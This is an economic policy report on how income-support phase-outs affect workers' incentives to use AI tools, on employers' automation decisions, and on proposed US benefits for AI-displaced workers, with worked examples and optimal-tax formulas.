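A phase-out can also reduce how much income a worker loses by not using an AI tool. Suppose her competitors adopt the tool and prices fall by a sixth. She still earns $40,000 if she uses it, but only about $33,300 for the same hours if she doesn't. At an 80% rate, that difference lowers her total income by only $1,300, compared with $4,700 at a 30% rate. The tool would still save her time, since without it she would have to work more hours than her competitors to match their earnings, but she is under less financial pressure to learn it soon.

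### What happens to the time employees save?

An employee on a fixed salary earns no extra income by working faster unless she also gets a raise, a bonus or a better job, so until then, working faster doesn't reduce her benefits under the phase-out.

The share of work hours that generative AI saves American workers rose from 1.4% in late 2024 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. These figures count people who don't use AI as saving nothing. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39% of employed adults used it for work in the previous week, which implies that users save roughly 5% to 6% of their hours. All of these time savings are based on workers' own estimates.

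The bookkeeper saves a sixth of her time, which is far above average, though some workers do report savings that large. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 20,000 American workers, including self-employed and gig workers. They found that 9% say AI saves them at least eight hours a week, and that this group accounts for more than half of all hours saved.

Low earners, who are the most likely to face steep phase-outs, save the least time with AI. In households earning under $50,000, 19% of workers say AI saves them an hour or more a week, compared with 54% in households earning at least $100,000. Low-paid jobs also involve less of the writing, coding and analysis that AI does well, so this gap doesn't show that phase-outs discourage AI use.

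Studies disagree about what workers do with the time AI saves them. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in 2025. Those who had used AI in the past week saved 3.8% of their working time on average, but people who saved more time did not produce more. Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gain mainly as leisure on the job. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports that 85% of users in Denmark said they moved the saved time to other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. Part of the difference may arise because the Korean survey calculated leisure from reported hours, while the Danish survey asked people directly, and some may not want to admit to longer breaks.

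Neither study covers benefits, but the Korean result suggests that even without a phase-out, many workers would use AI to save time rather than produce more, because producing more would not raise their pay.

Humlum and Vestergaard also linked their survey of 25,000 workers to payroll records. Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, people who used AI chatbots earned no more than similar people who didn't, and the data rule out an average effect larger than 2%. A 2% raise on a $40,000 salary is $800. A worker would keep $560 of that at a 30% effective marginal tax rate and $160 at an 80% rate. The records end in December 2024, and AI tools have improved considerably since then.

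Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, report that pay rose in the American occupations most exposed to AI, while unemployment didn't change. They compare occupations, so they can't tell whether people who used the tools gained more than colleagues who didn't. The Danish study is better evidence on that point. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, is less optimistic, arguing that AI is holding down wages without changing the number of jobs (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*).

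Changing jobs may be the main way employees turn AI skills into income. In Denmark, earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for AI users who switched occupations than for other employed workers, although too few switched to affect the average. A phase-out would offset part of these gains, as it does with gains from retraining.

Many employees also expect little reward for being more productive. *AI at Work* (2026) reports that only 6% of workers in a survey by the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative and the polling firm Ipsos thought most or all of the benefits of AI would go to workers. Lazer and colleagues found that where almost everyone uses AI, 66% of workers say their employer now expects more of them, compared with 25% where only a few people use it.

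Workers may not use a useful tool even when it is free and no phase-out is involved. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese medical-device company that gave about 5,000 employees an AI assistant. In the first month, 14.8% tried it. The company then required 200 queries a month and fined employees who repeatedly fell short. Among employees who used the assistant, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. About 31% of the queries were repeated or unrelated to work.

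When some branches cut the query target to 100, the number of queries fell by 30%, almost entirely because employees submitted fewer useless ones, and sales per salesperson rose by 7%. A benefit program that required recipients to use AI tools a set number of times would probably also encourage useless queries.

### Starting a business while on benefits

AI tools make it easier for a laid-off worker to run a small business alone, but she may lose her UI before the business makes any money. The state can decide that she is not available for work if she spends the whole week on her business, as it can if she takes an unapproved training course. She generally has to report the work she does in each week she claims, even if her clients haven't paid her yet. In most states, her earnings reduce her benefit under the usual rules for part-time work.

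New York bases the reduction on hours instead. A claimant keeps her full benefit if she works up to 10 hours a week and loses all of it above 30. If an AI tool raises her business earnings from $25 to $30 an hour and her hours don't change, her benefit stays the same, so this kind of rule gives her good reason to use the tool.

Federal law also allows states to run Self-Employment Assistance programs, which pay the normal weekly UI amount to people who work full time on starting a business. Participants don't have to look for a job, and their business income doesn't reduce the payment. But only a handful of states run one. Applicants must be likely to use up their UI, and a state can enroll no more than 5% of its UI recipients.

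SNAP counts a business's profit after costs and usually averages it over several months or a year, so one good month has a limited effect on benefits. For a family with no housing deduction, each extra $100 of monthly profit reduces the benefit by $24. Where the state deducts actual expenses, a $100 AI subscription costs the family $76 because their SNAP benefit rises by $24. The self-employed also pay both halves of the payroll tax, or about 14% of profit. For a parent of two whose profits are still low, the EITC grows with profit and roughly offsets both the tax and the SNAP loss.

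Work requirements can penalize a worker who uses AI tools to work fewer hours. Suppose a self-employed adult without children works 90 hours a month and must work at least 80 to keep SNAP. If AI tools make her 20% faster and she does the same amount of work, she will finish in 75 hours and could lose her benefit.

### How benefits affect employers' decisions to automate

Employers also choose how much to use AI, and benefits for laid-off workers can change how much layoffs cost employers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model competing firms that each decide what share of their jobs to automate. A firm keeps all the savings from replacing a worker, but the worker then spends less, and all the firms in the industry share the lost sales. Each firm ignores most of the damage its layoffs cause, so together they automate more than would maximize their combined profits.

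The size of the damage depends on how much of the worker's lost pay a new job or benefits replace:

*Lost sales per layoff = share of pay spent in the industry × share of lost pay not replaced × wage*

*Share of jobs automated = (saving per job − lost sales ÷ number of firms) ÷ adjustment cost*

The share that maximizes combined profits follows from the same formula without dividing the lost sales by the number of firms.

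Suppose ten firms each pay $50,000 for a job that AI can do for $15,000. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and those who are laid off replace 30% of their lost pay with other income. Each layoff then saves the firm $35,000 before adjustment costs but reduces the industry's sales by $17,500, of which the firm loses only $1,750. The adjustment cost rises with each layoff because each further job is harder to automate, and it reaches $50,000 for the last one.

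| Policy | Share of jobs firms automate | Share that would maximize their combined profits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No new policy | 66.5% | 35% |
| Universal basic income (UBI) | 66.5% | 35% |
| Government benefits that raise the share of lost pay replaced to 60% | 68% | 50% |
| Severance of $15,000 per layoff, paid by the employer | 38% | 20% |
| Tax of $15,750 per automated job | 35% | 35% |

A UBI changes neither share because a worker receives it both before and after she loses her job, so the layoff reduces her spending by as much as it would without one. A benefit only for displaced workers replaces some of the lost spending. This makes automation less harmful, which narrows the gap between the two shares, but firms automate slightly more because they lose fewer sales.

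A benefit with a phase-out is closer to the targeted kind. The $18,000 benefit from the first section, which has a 50% phase-out, pays nothing to someone earning $50,000. If she loses that job and has no other earnings, she receives the full $18,000, or 36% of her former pay. This design reduces her gain from taking a new job, and it also supports the sales of the firms that laid her off.

### How far to trust the model

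These results depend on several strong assumptions. Workers must spend more of their income on the industry's products than its owners do, and displaced workers must not recover all of their lost pay. If displaced workers moved quickly into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. The industry must also have several competing firms, because a monopoly would bear all of the lost sales. With a thousand firms, each one's share of the loss is so small that targeted benefits would hardly change its decision.

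The model also adds benefit payments to consumer spending without subtracting the taxes that finance them. It treats the share of lost pay that workers recover as fixed, although Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that generous benefits could weaken the incentive to retrain or change jobs.

A recent survey found little sign of such a spiral. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*, and nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment by only 0.7% over the next three years. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas present the trap as a risk if layoffs become faster and more widespread, not as something already happening.

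### When employers pay for the benefits

In the model, severance narrows the gap as much as government benefits that replace the same amount of pay. But it also cuts automation sharply, because the firm pays the severance. The table overstates this drop in automation for a one-time payment, since the model covers a single period. If automating a job saves $35,000 a year for five years, a $15,000 severance payment is less than 9% of the total savings.

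In the United States, a firm whose former workers draw more unemployment insurance (UI) benefits usually pays a higher UI tax rate in later years, up to a maximum. Once a firm reaches the maximum, another layoff adds little or nothing to its future taxes, so the tax has the least effect on firms that lay off the most people. Raising the maximum would make large layoffs more expensive.

A charge for each layoff could lead employers to act in ways that hurt other workers. It makes hiring riskier, and a firm can avoid it by not replacing people who leave or by using contractors. A tax on each automated job would also cover positions that disappear without a layoff, but the government would have to work out which jobs AI had replaced.

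### When to tax AI

*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) adds another reason to tax AI, based on workers' incentives instead of lost sales. In the paper's model, workers are either cognitive or manual, and the government wants to redistribute income between the two groups. But better-paid workers can choose to earn less and collect the support meant for the other group.

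As long as cognitive workers are the ones with a reason to earn less, more AI makes redistribution easier, because it narrows their pay advantage and makes earning less a worse deal. The best policy is then to subsidize AI. Once AI has lowered cognitive pay enough that cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs, more AI makes redistribution harder, and the best policy is to tax it. Adding a UBI doesn't change either conclusion.

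The model gives no tax rate or date for the switch, and it doesn't include unemployment, so it can't show how to support someone who has lost her job. But a phase-out also creates the model's central problem, that support for low earners gives others a reason to earn less. A government that set its benefit schedule and its AI tax separately could misjudge both, because AI changes the wages that determine who gains by earning less.

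## What do current proposals for AI-displaced workers pay, and what rates do they imply?

Most proposals for workers displaced by AI are more specific about who pays for the support than about how it shrinks when someone finds work. The clearest exception is Senator Ron Wyden's unemployment bill of October 2026. Under its minimum standards, a worker who lost a $60,000 job would face a participation tax rate of about 90% on a $50,000 job offer while her benefits last. Universal dividends do not phase out, but they can still cause a family to lose its other benefits.

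### The main proposals

Wyden's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would raise ordinary unemployment insurance (UI) and create two new payments. *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (Senate Finance Committee, 2026) describes "Transition Wages" for people displaced by AI who retrain, and a jobseeker's allowance for people UI doesn't cover, such as gig workers. An earlier version, summarized by the Senate Finance Committee (2023), set the allowance at $250 a week.

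Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would tax the AI industry to pay for training, national service jobs and higher unemployment benefits. The endorsements in his office's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) give no benefit amounts.

A House bill would tax large AI companies on the tokens their models process or on their AI revenue, whichever raises more. The money would create jobs in areas such as construction, child care and elder care, according to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026). A New Jersey bill would give workers displaced by AI an extra 26 weeks of UI, according to MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*. The Hill reports that Third Way, a centrist think tank, wants better UI and federal wage insurance for people AI pushes into lower-paid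 jobs.

In the table, "not specified" means that the documents named above give no figure or rule.

| Proposal | Who qualifies | Amount and duration | When the recipient takes a full-time job | As pay rises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wyden: ordinary UI | Insured workers who lose a job through no fault of their own | 75% of old pay, up to a state cap, for at least 26 weeks | Benefit ends, for a rate of about 90% on the $50,000 offer | In part-time work, up to 100%, then a cliff |
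| Wyden: Transition Wages | Workers displaced by AI who retrain | Amount not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Wyden: jobseeker's allowance | Unemployed people outside UI | $250 a week in the 2023 version | 46% on a $28,000 job if the allowance ends | Not specified |
| Kelly: higher UI | Unemployed workers | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| House token tax | People hired into the new jobs | A wage, amount not specified | No cash benefit to lose | No phase-out |
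| New Jersey | Workers displaced by AI | 26 more weeks of UI | Same as ordinary UI | Same as ordinary UI |
| Third Way: wage insurance | Workers displaced by AI into lower-paid jobs | Temporary, amount not specified | Payment starts | Not specified |

Other bills pay for training or retention. U.S. Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026) would set up a national board to support training and education. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler propose a tax credit for employers that covers 30% of AI training costs, up to $2,500 per employee each year. The employer receives the credit, so it does not reduce what a worker gains from a raise.

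### How Wyden's bill changes the reward for a job

Wyden's bill would require states to pay at least 75% of a worker's average weekly pay in their highest-paid recent quarter, up to a state cap. The cap would have to be at least two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. Many states now replace about half of a worker's pay, often with a lower cap.

The worker with the $60,000 job earned $1,154 a week. In a state where the average weekly wage is at least $1,300, she would receive $865 a week in benefits, or $45,000 a year. The $50,000 job would pay only $5,000 a year more than her benefits, and payroll tax would take $3,825 of that. Under New York's current rules, the same job adds $20,000 before tax. A $40,000 job would pay less than her benefits for as long as they lasted.

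She could draw $22,500 over 26 weeks, compared with at most $14,976 in New York and $3,300 in Florida today. Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%. In that case, she could give up as much as $45,000 in benefits, equal to 90% of her first year's pay, by taking the $50,000 job on her first day of unemployment.

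The bill is also more generous to part-time workers. A state would have to ignore earnings of up to one-third of the weekly benefit. If it then cut the benefit by a dollar for each further dollar earned, and stopped paying once her earnings reached the full benefit, she would face this schedule:

| Weekly pay | UI | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $865 | $865 |
| $288 | $865 | $1,153 |
| $600 | $553 | $1,153 |
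| $864 | $289 | $1,153 |
| $866 | $0 | $866 |
| $962 (the $50,000 job) | $0 | $962 |

With $288 of part-time pay, she would have almost exactly her old full-time wage, and $191 a week more than the $50,000 job pays. She would have to keep looking for more work, and states can generally stop benefits for someone who refuses a suitable offer, so she could not always turn down such a job and keep her benefits.

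The bill lets states decide how much to reduce benefits for earnings above the disregard. As under current rules, a lower reduction rate would enlarge the cliff. At 50 cents per dollar, the drop in benefits at the eligibility cutoff would grow from about $289 a week to $577. A state could instead remove the drop by letting people claim partial benefits until the formula reduced them to zero, which would happen at about $1,154 of weekly pay with a dollar-for-dollar reduction.

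Transition Wages, like other temporary benefits paid during a course, could encourage retraining. Blake reports that workers could get up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrain, and cites a Roll Call article describing income support of up to two years. A trainee who could lose that support by taking a job would have less reason to leave a course early, even for a good offer.

### Insurance and dividends

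Several researchers propose new forms of insurance. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* describes one and estimates its cost. The economist Ioana Marinescu would pair adjustment insurance with a universal dividend.

For any insurance that stops when a new job starts,

*Participation tax rate = share of old pay replaced × old pay ÷ new pay*

The rate is therefore highest for people who must take the largest pay cuts. Wage insurance of the kind Third Way favors would help them most. The last column assumes that the insurance covers half of lost wages, as the American trade program did.

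| New job's pay | UI replaces 50% | UI replaces 75% | UI replaces 75%, plus wage insurance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as the old job | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 20% lower | 63% | 94% | 81% |
| 40% lower | 83% | 125% | 92% |

Wage insurance would thus fix the worst problem with a 75% benefit, that some full-time jobs pay less than unemployment. But a worker would still gain little immediately from taking a much lower-paid job.

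A dividend that everyone receives also lowers the rate, because the worker keeps it when she takes a job. Suppose the government wants to give the worker $865 a week while she is unemployed. If $100 of that is the dividend, her insurance is only $765, and her participation tax rate on the $50,000 job falls from 90% to 80%. But paying $100 a week to about 270 million American adults would cost roughly $1.4 trillion a year.

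Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, has proposed an "AI Dividend." Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in those companies. Income from these shares would not discourage work if everyone received it regardless of earnings.

The heads of the two largest companies on that list have discussed similar ideas. Osmonbekov reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models, to be "redistributed in some way." OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with Sanders that the public should have a stake in AI companies. Neither idea is enough to calculate a participation tax rate, which depends on who receives the money and whether they keep it when they work. A 3% tax would have to apply to about $47 trillion of AI revenue a year to pay for the $100 weekly dividend, more than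 the US economy produces.

The House bill avoids phase-outs by paying wages, but a public job can still reduce the reward for moving to a private one. A worker who earns $40,000 in a public job gains only $5,000 by taking a private job at $45,000. But unlike an unemployment benefit, the public job gives her recent work experience to show an employer.

Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026) describes a plan by Senator Brian Schatz that would tax AI companies to pay for retraining with a living stipend and health benefits. The plan would also subsidize state and local governments that hire displaced workers.

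Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, wants labor unions to run a revamped system of unemployment benefits and retraining. That would not change the rates, but unions might explain them better than a government agency does, and the Norwegian letters showed that a clear explanation alone can change how much people work.

### Proving that AI caused the job loss

A requirement to prove that AI caused a layoff creates a threshold unrelated to income. Suppose two New Jersey workers lose $60,000 jobs and each draws $600 a week in UI. One lost her job to AI and the other because her employer lost a contract. Under the New Jersey bill, the first could draw up to $15,600 more.

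After 26 weeks, the first worker would face a 62% participation tax rate on a $50,000 job, while the second would face a rate of zero only because her support had run out.

Extra benefits could also affect people who still have jobs. A worker who expects AI to replace her may be better off waiting for a layoff that qualifies her for the benefits than taking another job early.

Employers' explanations are an unreliable test of whether AI caused a layoff because companies can have reasons to blame AI or to deny its role. Brookings notes that critics call some recent announcements "AI washing," in which companies cite AI to cover up earlier over-hiring. New Jersey's bill would require 90 days' notice of larger layoffs caused by AI, with penalties of up to $3,000 per affected employee, so an employer that wanted to cut jobs quickly would have reason to give another cause.

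A bipartisan bill in Congress, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would require layoff notices to give workers basic information when AI is a "substantial factor," according to Senator Hickenlooper's office. These notices would help researchers count such layoffs and could also help determine who qualifies for benefits. But "substantial" is a matter of judgment. If a company cuts 100 jobs after sales fall by a fifth and AI takes over some of the remaining work, it could reasonably attribute the cuts to the fall in sales, AI, or both. A freelance translator who loses her clients to AI would get no notice because she has no employer.

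The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* calls for stronger support for people who lose a job "for any reason," so workers would not have to prove that AI displaced them. Equitable Growth likewise wants UI to last longer, replace more pay and be easier to qualify for. Wyden's changes to ordinary UI would not require such proof either, but his Transition Wages are for people displaced by technological change and would need some test of cause.

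Covering everyone costs more than covering only people displaced by AI, but the government would not have to investigate each layoff, and workers with the same losses would get the same help.

### Triggers that depend on the whole economy

An economy-wide trigger can make a benefit more generous for everyone at once, regardless of why they lost their jobs. Under Wyden's bill, the worker receiving $865 a week could draw another $22,500 if unemployment reached 8.5% and her benefits lasted 52 weeks. That extra money would depend on how many other people were out of work rather than on anything she did.

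A single national or state unemployment rate can also miss large job losses among one group. Suppose unemployment starts at 4.5% in a labor force of 170 million. Another 6.8 million people would have to become unemployed for the rate to reach 8.5%. If AI put 3 million office workers out of work, the rate would rise by less than two points. It would rise even less if some of them retired or took much lower-paid jobs, because neither group counts as unemployed.

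Ending extended benefits creates a similar problem. If an extension ended as soon as unemployment fell below the trigger, a worker in her thirtieth week could lose her benefits even though a colleague laid off six months earlier had received the full 52 weeks. Wyden's bill includes a section on people's remaining benefits when a state's extended-benefit period ends.

The House bill instead ties its tax rate to unemployment. The rate is 2% on tokens or 3% on revenue when unemployment is 5% or less, and it rises with unemployment. This raises more money for jobs when more people need them, without suddenly changing any one worker's benefit.

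GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* recommends policies that governments can scale as AI's effects on work become clearer. A trigger for scaling them could use several measures, such as long-term unemployment and falling employment in particular occupations. This would catch more kinds of job loss, but workers would find it harder to predict how long their support would last.

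### When a new payment counts as income

A new payment can reduce a worker's existing benefits even if the payment itself never phases out. SNAP would usually count it as income, while Medicaid for most working-age adults and marketplace health subsidies use a measure based mainly on taxable income. To protect all three benefits, Congress would usually have to make the payment tax-free and separately exclude it from the income SNAP counts.

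A mother of two who earns $28,000 gets about $313 a month from SNAP, assuming no housing deduction and no other support. A universal dividend of $500 a month would cut her SNAP benefit by $150 if the program counted it as income, leaving her $350 a month better off.

The dividend would also bring the SNAP cliff closer. In a state that uses the federal limit of $2,960 a month for a family of three, she could earn only $2,460 a month, or $29,520 a year, before losing SNAP, compared with $35,520 a year without the dividend. A $1,600 raise would take her over the new limit and cost her the remaining $163 a month of SNAP, or about $1,960 a year. She would also owe payroll tax on the raise and lose part of her EITC. The dividend itself would not shrink as she earned more, but because SNAP counts it as income, the raise would leave her worse off.

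For Medicaid, the problem can arise while a worker is still unemployed. In states that expanded the program, the 2026 limit for a single adult is 138% of the poverty line, or about $1,835 a month ($424 a week). The $250 jobseeker's allowance would leave her below the limit if she had no other income, but the $865 benefit would put her well above it. She might then qualify for marketplace subsidies, but would usually have to pay part of the premium.

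Higher unemployment benefits can also push someone over the marketplace income limit of $62,600. Suppose a single worker earning $75,000 a year loses her job at the end of June, draws UI for 13 weeks, and starts a job in October that pays $5,000 a month without health insurance. She buys a marketplace plan for the second half of the year whose full price is $7,000.

| | UI of $450 a week | UI of $900 a week |
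| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay from both jobs | $52,500 | $52,500 |
| UI | $5,850 | $11,700 |
| Income for the year | $58,350 | $64,200 |
| Health insurance subsidy | About $4,100 | $0 |

The higher benefit gives her another $5,850 but costs her a subsidy of about $4,100, so she is only $1,750 better off before income tax.

Wyden's bill includes a section on how the EITC treats unemployment compensation. Who gains from such a rule depends on its form. Suppose two unmarried mothers of two each draw $11,700 in UI, and one earned $25,000 before an April layoff while the other had no earnings that year. If the credit ignored UI, the first mother would gain about $2,460 and the second would still get nothing. If UI counted as earnings, the first mother's credit would not change, but the second would receive $4,680.

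SNAP, Medicaid and marketplace subsidies do not appear in any of the bill's section headings. Schatz's plan would reduce the health insurance problem by giving trainees health benefits and a stipend. The House bill has an advantage because wages from a public job count toward the EITC. The mother of two would get a credit of about $6,450 with a $28,000 public job, but no credit if her only income were $28,000 in unemployment benefits under current law.

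### Where the bills stand in December 2026

None of these bills has become law.

| Proposal | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Wyden's unemployment bill | Draft text released on October 23, 2026 |
| Kelly's bill | Introduced by September 24, 2026 |
| House token-tax bill | Introduced shortly before September 1, 2026 |
| Warner's training bill | Text released in July 2026 |
| Schatz's retraining plan | In preparation in February 2026 |
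| New Jersey's AI displacement bill | Proposed, as of August 2026 |

CBS News reported in *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* that Wyden had introduced the unemployment bill, but the Senate Finance Committee describes it as draft legislation. Federal bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced.

Their prospects improved in November, when Democrats won control of the House and the Senate, as Harris (2026) notes in *The First 10 Things Congress Should Do for Working Families*. President Trump could still veto a bill, and most legislation needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. Even if Wyden's bill passed early in 2027, states would have until January 1, 2028 to adopt the new minimum benefits, so many workers laid off that year could depend on the current rules.

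## How steep should a phase-out be, and does the answer change if jobs are scarce?

In economic theory, the best phase-out rate depends on how support affects work. If support mainly affects how much people work, theory favors a high guarantee with a steep phase-out. If it mainly affects whether they work at all, theory favors a lower guarantee with a subsidy for low-paid jobs. When jobs are scarce, the case for a high guarantee is stronger and a steep phase-out does less harm.

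### Who loses from a steeper rate

A gentle phase-out weakens incentives less than a steep one, but it costs more and affects many more people. Economists who use optimal tax theory weigh these effects by treating taxes and benefits as one schedule and working out what happens if the government raises the marginal tax rate slightly over a narrow range of earnings.

Suppose it raises the rate on earnings between $28,000 and $29,000 from 50% to 51%, in a region where 2,000 workers earn an amount in that range and 60,000 earn more:

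- The 60,000 higher earners each lose $10, so the government gains $600,000.
- The 2,000 workers in the range keep 49 cents of an extra dollar instead of 50, a drop of 2%. If their earnings fall by a quarter of that percentage, or about $140 each, the government loses about $143,000.
- If the government values a dollar in the higher earners' hands at 60 cents of public money, it counts their loss as $360,000.

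The government comes out about $97,000 ahead, so it should raise the rate further. The gains run out at about 63%, according to a formula that the economists James Mirrlees, Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez developed. Leaving out income effects, it is

*t ÷ (1 − t) = (1 ÷ e) × (N ÷ (z × n)) × (1 − G)*

Here t is the effective marginal tax rate at earnings of z, and e is the percentage by which earnings rise when take-home pay for extra work rises by 1%. N is the number of people who earn more than z, and n is the number of people per dollar of earnings near z. For example, if 2,000 people have earnings within a $1,000 range around z, n is 2. G is the value of a dollar to people who earn more than z, relative to a dollar of public money.

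High rates do the least damage where few people face them and many people earn more, which is usually the case at low earnings. A gentle phase-out that continues from $36,000 to $72,000 affects far more workers. Researchers can estimate e and count the people at each earnings level, but G is a value judgment. Piketty and Saez stress in *Optimal Labor Income Taxation* (2013) that neither theory nor evidence can settle the political debate.

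### Guarantee an income or subsidize work?

For the first dollars that a person without a job could earn, the formula becomes

*Rate = (g₀ − 1) ÷ (g₀ − 1 + e₀)*

Let g₀ be the value of a dollar to someone without work, relative to a dollar spread over everyone, and let e₀ be the percentage fall in the number of people without work when workers keep 1% more of their first earnings. If g₀ is 3 and e₀ is 0.5, the best phase-out rate is 80%. This reserves most of the money for people with no earnings, who need it most.

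This result assumes that people adjust their work a little at a time. Saez (2002), in *Optimal Income Transfer Programs*, also considers people who can only take a job at their skill level or stay out of work. Rearranged as a participation tax rate, the result for them is

*Participation tax rate = (1 − g₁) ÷ (1 − g₁ + p)*

Here g₁ is the value of a dollar to people in that job, and p is the percentage by which the number of people in it rises when the gain from working rises by 1%. If g₁ is 1.1 and p is 0.5, the rate is −25%, so someone in a $10,000 job should get $2,500 more in support than someone with no job. The subsidy helps people the government wants to help, and nobody in a better-paid job can switch to a lower-paid one to claim it. If people could switch, as some women in Connecticut apparently did, the subsidy would cost more and lead some people to work less.

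For a $50,000 job, g₁ might be 0.8. The best participation tax rate is then 29% if p is 0.5, but 67% if p is 0.1. A high rate therefore does limited harm if a displaced office worker would return to work anyway.

Saez simulates schedules that allow for both kinds of response. The cases below differ only in how strongly low earners respond to the gain from having a job. Amounts are in 1996 dollars, and prices have roughly doubled since.

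| Value of p for low earners | Guarantee | Average rate up to $6,000 | Average rate from $6,000 to $15,000 | Gain from taking a $6,000 job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $9,900 | 83% | 67% | About $1,000 |
| 0.5 | $7,300 | 37% | 60% | About $3,800 |
| 1 | $4,500 | −8% | 51% | About $6,500 |

A person who takes the $6,000 job ends up with about $11,000 under every schedule. The schedules differ mainly in how much they pay someone without a job, which ranges from $4,500 to $9,900.

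Saez considers 0.5 a plausible value, partly because of the studies of single mothers and the EITC that Kleven disputes. If Kleven is right, the best schedule is closer to the first row. The choice of schedule depends as much on how strongly a government favors redistribution as on this evidence. A government with a much stronger preference for redistribution would choose a guarantee of $11,200 and an initial rate of 54% even if p were 1. One with a weak preference would choose a guarantee of $540 and subsidize the first $6,000 of earnings at about 5%.

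None of the schedules in the table has low rates throughout. Diamond and Saez likewise recommend subsidizing the earnings of low-income families and then phasing out the subsidy at high rates. In the middle case, the steep range is roughly $12,000 to $30,000 in today's prices. The mother earning $28,000 is in that range, but her rate of 88% to 103% is well above the simulation's 60%. The comparison is loose because the simulation covers individuals, not families.

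Saez notes that the value a government places on helping people without work depends on whether it thinks they are unable or unwilling to work. A person who has lost her job to AI and is looking for another has a strong claim to help, which favors a high guarantee. But long unemployment can reduce a worker's later wages, an effect the simulations leave out. If the effect is large, it favors subsidizing work.

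### When there aren't enough jobs

These models assume that anyone who wants a job at her skill level can get one. Suppose 100 laid-off bookkeepers compete for 60 openings. A bookkeeper who searches harder improves her own chances but reduces the others', because 40 will remain unemployed however hard they all search.

A shortage like this weakens the usual objection to generous unemployment insurance (UI). If a higher benefit leads one bookkeeper to turn down an opening, another can take it and stop drawing UI, so the government's bill barely changes. The benefit also protects the 40 people left without a job. Dynan and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Landais, Michaillat and Saez, which showed that UI should replace a larger share of lost pay when jobs are scarce. But generous benefits may also lead applicants to hold out for higher wages, and employers may then offer fewer than 60 jobs.

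Job scarcity also makes a steep phase-out less harmful, because weaker work incentives no longer do much to raise unemployment. If the shortage reduces e₀ from 0.5 to 0.2, the best phase-out rate on the first dollars earned rises from 80% to 91%. This is only a rough guide, since the formula was not designed for job shortages, but it suggests that scarcity is a better argument for raising the guarantee than for lowering the phase-out rate.

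The case for subsidizing workers' wages is weaker when jobs are scarce. A subsidy draws more people into the job search, which lowers each person's chance of finding work and may let employers pay less. Suppose a $1 subsidy therefore improves workers' prospects by only 80 cents. If the government values an extra dollar for these workers at $1.10 (g₁ = 1.1), it values that improvement at 88 cents, less than the subsidy costs, so it should no longer pay people more for working than for being out of work.

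A subsidy can still help if it leads employers to create jobs. But if AI can do a $50,000 job for $15,000, as in the earlier example of competing firms, the subsidy would have to be $35,000 a year for the worker to cost no more than the software.

### Temporary displacement and a lasting shortage

Dynan and colleagues describe two scenarios in which AI causes large job losses. They do not say how likely either one is.

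| | New jobs emerge | Lasting shortage of jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra productivity growth per year | 0.5 points | 1 point |
| Unemployment rate | 1 point higher within a decade | 2 points higher after three decades |
| Labor force participation | 1 point lower within a decade | 4 points lower after three decades |
| Who gets the extra income | The top fifth, from work and capital | Owners of capital in the top fifth |
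| Added policy options | More UI, wage insurance and training | Job subsidies, public jobs, earlier retirement, shorter working weeks and a universal basic income (UBI) |

In the first scenario, about 3 million people are affected at any one time. Jobs exist, but many of these people lack the skills to do them. Incentives to search and retrain still matter, because a worker who learns the right skills can fill a job that might otherwise stay empty. But this may take her more than six months. Dynan and colleagues cite evidence that unemployed people search harder and accept lower pay when their benefits are about to end. They suggest making longer benefits conditional on steps such as training. A generous benefit that lasts a year or two and continues during training would fit this scenario better than a permanent guarantee.

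Dynan and colleagues note that in the second scenario, policymakers may not worry much if support leads people to work less. Shorter hours could even spread the available work among more people. At 40 hours a week each, the 60 bookkeeping jobs provide 2,400 hours, enough for 75 people working 32 hours. A phase-out that makes the last eight hours unattractive could encourage this sharing, but only if employers agree to split jobs.

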